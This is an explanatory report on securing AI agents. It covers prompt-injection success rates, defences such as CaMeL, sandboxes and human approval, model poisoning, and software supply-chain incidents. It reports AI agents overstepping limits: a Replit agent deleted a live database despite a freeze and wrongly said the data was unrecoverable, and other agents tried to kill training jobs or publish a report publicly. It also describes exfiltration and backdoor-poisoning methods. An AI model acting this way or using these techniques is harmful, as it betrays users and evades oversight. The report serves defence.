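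### Attack success rates of current models

PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, tested 22 models on its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*. The benchmark adapts realistic professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks based on those the company's researchers have found in real products. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. Automatic checks determine whether each attack succeeded. The table gives selected results with 95% confidence intervals.

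| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The choice of model clearly matters a great deal. OpenAI's attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Moonshot's newer model did worse than its older one, so a buyer can't assume an upgrade will help. The order at the top is less certain because the intervals for neighboring models overlap. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high attack success rates and advertises the benchmark as having the highest on leading models. An attack set built to succeed is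 a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

The laboratories report lower failure rates from their own tests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. The failure rate for indirect attacks thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the same approach that OpenAI uses in training, so the results may overstate the model's resistance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 also did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content than when users typed them.

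In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Google's Gemini models did best in PromptArmor's test.

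PromptArmor's rate for GPT-6 Astra is about 36 times OpenAI's. Both could be right, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. OpenAI also averages over individual attempts, so many weak attacks will lower its rate. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a cleaner way to make comparisons, in which the attacks adapt and the tester isolates one variable at a time. If the model, task and attack all change together, testers can't tell which one caused a higher rate.

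### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At the 0.21% rate that OpenAI reports, the chance is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000.

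Real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, and an attack that the model has recognized once will probably fail again. Suppose half of all targets can never be broken and each attack on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of breaking a randomly chosen target within 100 attacks is only 43%, because repetition doesn't help against the half that can't be broken. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed on 1% of targets and never on the rest, repetition doesn't raise the chance of success at all.

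Repeated attempts more than quadrupled attackers' success rate in a test by Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, the company's February 2026 system card reported that, without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

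An attacker who sees how the model responded can improve the next attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. In an experiment reported by Zorz, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen for their vulnerability. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need practice, and the failures may reveal the attack before it succeeds. This works only if the attacker practices on the defender's system and not on a private copy of the same product.

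An attack that works on one system may also work on others. The competition paper found attack templates that worked across many scenarios and models, but 95 attacks that succeeded on the open-weight model Qwen worked on none of the closed models. If an attacker sends the same text to 10,000 similar assistants and the average success rate is 0.21%, the expected number of successes is 21, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the assistants all share one model and one weakness, the actual number may be zero or several thousand.

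### Could a better model solve the problem?

The argument that developers cannot fully fix prompt injection inside the model starts from the premise that agents must let text from people who have no authority over them influence what they do. A mail assistant, for example, could not otherwise answer a question about a contract. A product that accepts only fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, can avoid this, but an agent that handles ordinary correspondence cannot.

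The next premise is that the model processes instructions and data in the same way. Researchers could change the architecture, for example by attaching to every token a permanent source label that no email could forge. This would improve on markers, but it would not be equivalent to a parameterised query, because a database can compare a surname without interpreting it, while an assistant has to interpret an email to answer it. The label would identify each sentence's source, but the model would still have to learn how much influence to give that sentence.

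It might learn this well enough if harmful instructions were recognizable, but by this argument they often aren't. "Please send the signed copy to our new address" could be a routine request or an attempted theft. PIPETTE addresses this by judging the action against the user's request rather than judging the instruction's wording. This stops an agent from sending money when the user asked for a summary. It is weaker when the attacker presents the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, a technique that Nasr and colleagues found to work. If the user asked the agent to send the signed copy, only the address may be wrong, and the agent needs another source to check it.

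Finally, a learned tendency isn't guaranteed to hold. Developers can test it only on a sample of inputs, however large, while an attacker looks for an input outside that sample. The best reply is that companies don't need a guarantee, since they already employ clerks who sometimes fall for forged letters. If training cuts the attack success rate by a factor of eighteen twice more, the remaining risk may be smaller than that of having a tired person do the same work.

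That reply is right about some uses, such as an assistant that summarizes newsletters, where an occasional failure is tolerable. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in PromptArmor's test also suggests that better training can make failures much rarer. The reply is less convincing for an assistant that can make payments. Copies of a model share their weaknesses, so an attacker with an ordinary subscription can practice on one in private before writing to a company that uses another. A forger can't prepare this way, because clerks differ from one another and visiting the same clerk 200 times will attract attention.

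## Limiting what an AI agent may do

Training cannot guarantee that an agent will never follow instructions in a stranger's text, so anyone who deploys one should assume that it sometimes will. It will also make mistakes on its own. In both cases, the agent's accounts and tools limit the harm it can do. If the wholesaler's invoice agent had been able to read supplier records but not edit them, the passage in the forged invoice could at worst have caused it to give the bookkeeper a misleading note.

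The principle of least privilege means giving each program or account only the permissions its task needs. Applying it is tedious because the ready-made roles that cloud services offer often grant more than the task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked the company's agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it.

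A program can also misuse permissions it needs by using them on behalf of someone who lacks them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

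An agent that uses one powerful account for everybody's requests is vulnerable to the same trick. Developers can instead have it act with the rights of whoever is asking, so a junior employee can't use it to open the personnel files. But if a stranger's email hijacks the agent while it is working for the finance director, the stranger can use the director's rights, just as EchoLeak used the employee's.

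### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions that do little harm alone are dangerous in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

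Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea by recommending that, within one session, an agent have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data.

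The mail assistant fails both tests, since it reads strangers' emails, searches the company's contracts and sends replies. Accepting email only from trusted senders would help, but an attacker could still break into a customer's mailbox and write from there. Without access to the contracts, the assistant couldn't tell customers when theirs end. The remaining option is to restrict sending, and Meta suggests allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. When a customer asks about a contract, ordinary software could take the recipient's address from the customer record and limit the search to that customer's files. The model would still write the reply, but it could not choose who receives it or include another customer's terms.

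A coding agent is harder to restrict because it reads packages, bug reports and web pages that strangers wrote, often has passwords for other services within reach, and can run commands that do almost anything. Restricting one tool achieves little if another can do the same thing. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open files that a project had marked as excluded, and its browser could visit only approved sites. Willison describes how PromptArmor got around both limits. The agent used a system command to read an excluded file, and the list of approved sites included one where anyone can set up a page that records whatever visitors send to it.

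It is also easy to overlook ways an agent can send data out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message loaded outside images, which could leak data by the same route as EchoLeak. Anthropic's Claude could follow only links that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name through the links it followed. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links found on pages it opens.

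Each rule also misses some cases. The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't cover an invoice agent that changes a supplier's bank details without sending any data out. The Rule of Two does cover this agent, which reads strangers' invoices and edits a sensitive system. But one of Meta's examples of a compliant design is a coding agent that reads only material from approved authors and can then work on live company systems with little human intervention. That agent could still destroy those systems by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not address.

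### A deletion without an attacker

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the project was under a freeze, and the agent had instructions not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then generated a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with a rollback. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

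Nobody had attacked the system. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the agent's context, and the agent's account could delete live data. If the database had blocked deletions from that account, the live data would have been safe from deletion whether or not the model followed the instruction. The rollback limited the damage and was available because it did not depend on the agent.

Anthropic reports two similar near misses at the company. In one, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the other, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped both. Neither case involved hostile instructions, so a filter that looks for them would not have helped.

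### CaMeL: planning before reading

Taking away a permission for a whole session also blocks harmless uses of it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, lets an agent act after reading untrusted text but prevents that text from determining which actions it takes. It builds on an earlier design by Willison in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works.

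Suppose an employee types, "Send Dana Hart the contract she asks for in her latest email." The planning model receives this sentence and descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program:

1. Get Dana Hart's latest email.
2. Have the reading model extract the contract's title and the address to send it to.
3. Fetch the contract with that title.
4. Send the contract to that address.

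An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The reading model receives the email but has no tools, and it can only return a title and an address in the required format. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Because the email came from outside, the title and address taken from it count as untrusted. Before step 4, the interpreter applies a policy, such as that a contract may go only to an address on its list of permitted readers. The interpreter sends the contract if the address in the email is the one on file for Dana Hart, and otherwise blocks the message or asks the employee.

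Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every contract to a stranger. The planning model never receives the instruction, the reading model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that would carry it out. A subtler attack gets the reading model to return the stranger's address as Dana Hart's. Willison's original design would have sent the contract to that address, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL's labels let the policy stop it. If the attack instead changes the title that the reading model returns, the protection depends on whether someone has recorded who may read each contract. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining such policies is a burden.

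CaMeL's guarantee covers which steps can run, not whether the data in them is true. An email can still cause a false summary or influence which planned branch the program follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to foresee what might appear on the screen, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for ordinary tool-using tasks. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could steer the agent down the branch for real cookie notices and on to an attacker's website. Policies are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

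The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents separate CaMeL protection and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated this request as its user's instruction, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. No agent broke its own rules. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

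CaMeL checks its policies only as each step runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before any of it runs. For example, if company policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the checker can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and show the planner where the problem is. The checker simplifies loops to make this possible, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

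### What the restrictions cost

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL effectively solved the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests confirm its security but find that it makes agents much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, ran CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, while SecureClaw completed 59.

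*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using attacks that adapted to the defense. Across five mostly small models, the attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time. When there was no attack, the models completed between 26% and 53% of tasks with CaMeL. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, completed 40% with CaMeL and 70% with no defense.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their fix for cooperating agents lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. They had first added a full description of each tool's output format, because the planner has to write code to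 handle results it has no access to. Differences in such details and in the models probably explain some of the variation between studies.

Better planning doesn't help when nobody can know the steps in advance. If an employee tells the mail assistant to "do whatever the client asks", the plan depends on the client's email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 tasks in AgentDojo that require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 new tasks that require this, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that isn't evidence that CaMeL is secure, because it didn't complete any of the tasks.

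Looser designs keep more of the agent's usefulness. ROPE lets the agent plan as it goes but accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the same open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent with ROPE completed 43% of them, compared with 47% for the undefended agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time with ROPE and 59% without it. The result needs repeating, because Ma also led the work on ROPE and GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model. Still, it suggests that controlling a few important values may reduce usefulness much less than fixing the whole plan.

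Many companies could avoid the problem by building narrower agents. A 2025 paper discussed by Willison proposes six design patterns, including CaMeL's. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so it examines which useful agents can resist injection. In the simplest pattern, the model picks one action from a fixed list and never sees the result. An agent like this could tell customers where their parcels are, and a hostile email could at worst make it look up the wrong parcel.

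### Sandboxes, budgets and identities

A coding agent can't work from a short list of actions, so its limits have to come from the computer it runs on. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system, not the model, controls which files and network addresses a program can reach. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes two examples. The tool nono fixes the agent's permissions at startup, blocks sensitive files and keeps passwords out of its memory. OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, can run each session's tools in a separate container, but only if the user turns this on, and its documentation warns that the container is not a perfect barrier.

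A sandbox would have stopped the Antigravity agent from reading the excluded file by another route, because the restriction would have applied to every command. But a sandbox can't distinguish proper from improper use of accounts the agent legitimately holds. If a sandboxed agent has the password to the live database, the database will accept its commands like any other user's.

Network limits restrict where an agent can send data. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outside requests that ChatGPT can make. Injected text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to use it to extract data. Willison approves of the mode because it enforces fixed rules that injected text cannot override, and notes that it implies weaker protection in the default settings. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at high risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.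 Attackers can also exploit the addresses an agent is permitted to contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers, so PromptArmor got it to upload the user's files to an account there that an attacker would control.

Spending limits reduce losses even from attacks that nobody has foreseen. Willison advises giving coding agents only passwords for test accounts with strict spending caps, so that a thief gains little from stealing them. For a payment agent, the bank could enforce a daily limit high enough for ordinary invoices but too low for an unusually large one.

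Agents also need their own accounts. If an agent logs in as an employee, the records can't show which of them deleted a file, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. With its own account, the agent can request a short-lived token from a login service for each task. The token identifies the agent and the person it is acting for, lists the permitted actions, and expires after, say, ten minutes. The mail server, for example, checks the token with every request. A stolen token is useless once it expires, but an attacker who hijacks the agent before then can do whatever the token permits, so limiting the permitted actions matters as much as the short expiry time.

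Standards for limiting what an AI agent may do are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked how organizations should identify and authorize agents, audit their actions, and prove afterwards who was responsible for them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The NIST center running the project, the NCCoE, has posted a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invites more on a rolling basis. For now, a company deploying agents has to adapt the login standards it already uses.

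Logs and reversible actions help after something has gone wrong. A useful log records each tool call with its inputs, the identity behind it and the contents of the agent's context at the time. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The company can make many actions reversible by moving deleted files to a holding area, saving emails as drafts or delaying payments until the evening. Backups should be under an account that the agent cannot use. Actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending a contract to a competitor, need a check beforehand.

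### What human approval catches

That check is usually a person. Meta's rule, CaMeL's policies and the wholesaler's procedure all fall back on someone to approve or reject an action. This works only if the person examines the action first, and there is now good evidence that people often don't. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking.

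Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behavior it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. That may explain the low overall rate but not the decline, which is what approval fatigue would produce.

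The same article announces "auto mode", which replaces most of these requests with a classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026.

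The classifier is therefore better than a tired person at reviewing routine commands, but it is less clear whether it can withstand a determined attacker. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, and they had been tuned against an older model. A separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, targeted the classifier itself, which still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier would catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look ordinary. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

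People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, and users have opinions about them. This suggests saving human approval for a few important decisions and showing the approver the relevant facts, taken from the company's records rather than the model's summary. The wholesaler's bookkeeper would do better with one request that shows a supplier's old and new account numbers side by side than with forty requests to open an attachment. The bookkeeper would then notice the change, but would still need a way to check whether the supplier had made it.

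## Models, packages, servers and stored data

A sandbox or an approval screen protects a company only if the software behind it is genuine. If someone has tampered with a library that the mail assistant runs on, the attacker's code can read the mailbox password directly, whatever the model is allowed to do. The company also stores prompts, documents and logs that outsiders would like to read. Most cases of tampered software and exposed data are ordinary computer security failures, and many, unlike prompt injection, have well-known fixes.

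### Model files that can run code

Suppose the company runs the mail assistant on downloaded weights. Weights are only numbers, but opening a file of them could run malicious code, because many developers have saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Python needs this to rebuild complicated objects, but it also lets whoever made the file have the computer delete documents or contact an outside server. The code runs while the file is loading, so testing the model's answers afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

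Scanning pickle files for dangerous instructions does not reliably catch malicious models. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. Both files were damaged partway through, which kept the scanner from analyzing them properly. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the harmful ones before it reached the damage.

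Hugging Face's own format, safetensors, removes the problem, whereas scanning only searches for it. A safetensors file contains a short header, which lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and, as with the data in a parameterized database query, never treats them as commands. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but an outside audit in 2023 found no way to make it run code.

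Storing models in a format that cannot hold commands is safer than filtering a format that can. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, kept its older format, but in January 2025 its loading function began accepting only a short list of data types by default. A few months later, a researcher showed that the same restricted mode in earlier versions could still run an attacker's code.

A downloaded model can run malicious code even when its weights file is safe, so checking the file extension is not enough. Some models come with Python files that describe an unusual design, and a popular loading library will run them if the developer switches on an option called "trust remote code". Other downloads include a template that arranges the conversation before the model processes it. In 2024, one library for running models on personal computers processed these templates without restrictions,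 so a malicious template could run code even though the weights were harmless.

### What signing a model proves

A safe format also doesn't show who made the file. The developer might publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, but this doesn't help if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is harder to forge because making one requires a secret key or a verified login.

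In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in one document and signs it. The company that downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Developers can sign with their own key or with the Sigstore service, which ties each signature to a login, such as a company email account, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, developers don't have to protect a signing key for years.

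A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed. Checking it catches a model that someone has since altered on a mirror site or in the company's own storage. The signature can't show that the model gives good answers, that its training data was clean, that the signer was honest or that the signer's account was under the right person's control at the time. The company also has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor with a similar name can produce a valid one.

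### Poisoned training data

If an attacker tampers with the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a harmful model. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally in tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes as models and their training data grow. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to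 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text, each containing the start of an ordinary page, then the trigger, then random tokens. They trained 72 models in all, repeating every setup three times.

After training on 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger was present and normal text when it was not. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, the attack on that model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

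Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This is the more practical worry for a company that adapts a model with outside contractors' examples, because it can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad entries.

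The study is strong evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but much weaker evidence that someone could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the researchers did not test complicated ones, such as an agent sending out files when it encounters the trigger. The largest model they tested was small compared with leading products. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

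A company that downloads a model cannot reliably search it for an unknown trigger. The company can choose a developer that documents its training data, and it can limit the model's permissions as it would to defend against prompt injection.

### The tampered Amazon coding extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install as a code editor extension. In July 2025, an intruder planted instructions in the extension for an agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The intruder told reporters they aimed to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

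The extension's source code was public, and anyone could propose a change, which would take effect only if a maintainer accepted it. But Amazon's build system, which turns source code into a finished program, could automatically build and test outsiders' proposals. This ran their code on a machine whose memory held the access token for the source repository. The intruder used this to extract the token, according to a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2025). The build system needed the token to fetch the code, but the token also allowed changes to it. The intruder used it to add the malicious text directly, and the release process automatically included the text in version 1.84.0.

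Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. The extension had more than 950,000 installations, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode. Only people who installed or updated to version 1.84.0 received the malicious text, so the number exposed was probably smaller.

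A mistake in the intruder's code prevented any damage. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that the code was "unsuccessful in executing" because of a syntax error. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both may describe the same event, in which the code started running and stopped at the error. Either way, users escaped harm by luck, because no safeguard had stopped the release.

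Either a read-only repository token or a rule against automatically building code proposed by strangers would have stopped the attack. AWS now recommends both to its customers. A person who compared the finished release with the list of approved changes could have caught the malicious code later. A signature would not have helped, because the code went out through Amazon's normal release process and any signature would have been genuine.

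Attackers can also exploit coding assistants through the projects that programmers open. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that let a malicious project's settings run commands once the user agreed to trust the project. AWS fixed it in June 2026.

### The hijacked Microsoft agent package

Programmers usually build agents using packages, which are ready-made pieces of code they install from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Microsoft publishes agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents, on PyPI. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it, 33 minutes apart.

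According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, the malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes in total. The second appeared after a clean version had replaced the first, so the first clean-up had not removed the attacker's ability to publish. By 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got in. The best clue is that researchers at Wiz found no matching release in Microsoft's public source code (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*), which suggests that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI.

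The malicious code collected passwords, access tokens and cloud credentials and sent them to an outside website. It ran every time Python started on the affected installation, even for programs that never used the framework. The rest of the package worked as usual, so no malfunction prompted users to investigate. Build servers were the most likely to be affected, because they often install the newest package versions automatically and hold the credentials for publishing a company's software.

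The package had about 41,000 downloads a week, which averages to roughly 180 in 45 minutes, and some of those would have been of older versions. The attacker used the free tier of a public web service to receive the data, and Read and colleagues confirmed that the service captured no more than 50 transmissions. One machine could send several, so the attacker may have received data from fewer than 50 victims. But a single transmission could contain working keys to a company's whole cloud account.

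Nobody can say what Microsoft should have done differently without knowing how the attacker got in. Its users could have protected themselves in two ways. A project that pinned its packages, by listing exact versions and their hashes, would have kept installing the previous version. Waiting a few days before accepting any new release would also have worked, since researchers found the problem within the hour. Both measures also delay urgent security fixes, so a company needs a quick way to make exceptions.

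Uninstalling the package was not enough, because Python's usual uninstall command starts Python, which ran the malicious code again. Microsoft advised affected users to rebuild their environments and replace any credentials that might have leaked, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

### Knowing what is installed

After an incident like this, the company needs to know whether any of its machines installed version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2, and which credentials those machines held. A software bill of materials lists every package in a product with its version. An AI bill of materials adds the models, agents, tools and MCP servers. Cycode reports that 81% of organizations it surveyed lacked full visibility into how they used AI in software development. Cycode sells products that address this problem, but whatever the exact figure, organizations can't pin or replace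 components they don't know they have.

Connectors belong in the inventory because they run as ordinary programs on the user's machine. In 2025, mcp-remote, a connector package with more than 437,000 downloads, had a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on computers that connected to it. Companies with an inventory could find the affected machines and update them.

An inventory goes out of date quickly when agents can add components themselves or when components change after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers copied popular "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that prepare an agent for a task, and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, the security team that found the copies, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of them, though downloads are not the same as victims.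 A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the first version. The inventory should record the hash of what the reviewer examined, so that a changed skill counts as a new one.

### Servers and databases open to anyone

An attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything if the company's data is already open to the internet. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become famous for its models, researchers at Wiz checked which of its computers were publicly reachable. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also run commands on the database from a web browser. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but there is no public evidence showing whether someone else had found it first.

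This failure was in how the database was secured, not in the model. A login requirement or a network rule that let only DeepSeek's own servers connect would have prevented it. Routine scans of the company's public addresses would have found the database as quickly as Wiz's scan did.

People who run their own models make the same mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, doesn't require a password. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Users can change one setting to reach it from another device, but if the computer has a public address, this may open it to everybody. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 different Ollama servers on the public internet, in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised support for tool use.

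That figure covers 293 days, and many of the servers appeared only briefly, so far fewer were open at any one moment. The researchers identified a stable core of about 23,000 servers that accounted for most of the activity. A server could also support tools without having a mailbox or database connected to it. Still, anyone who finds an open server can run the model at the owner's expense and may be able to use any connected tools.

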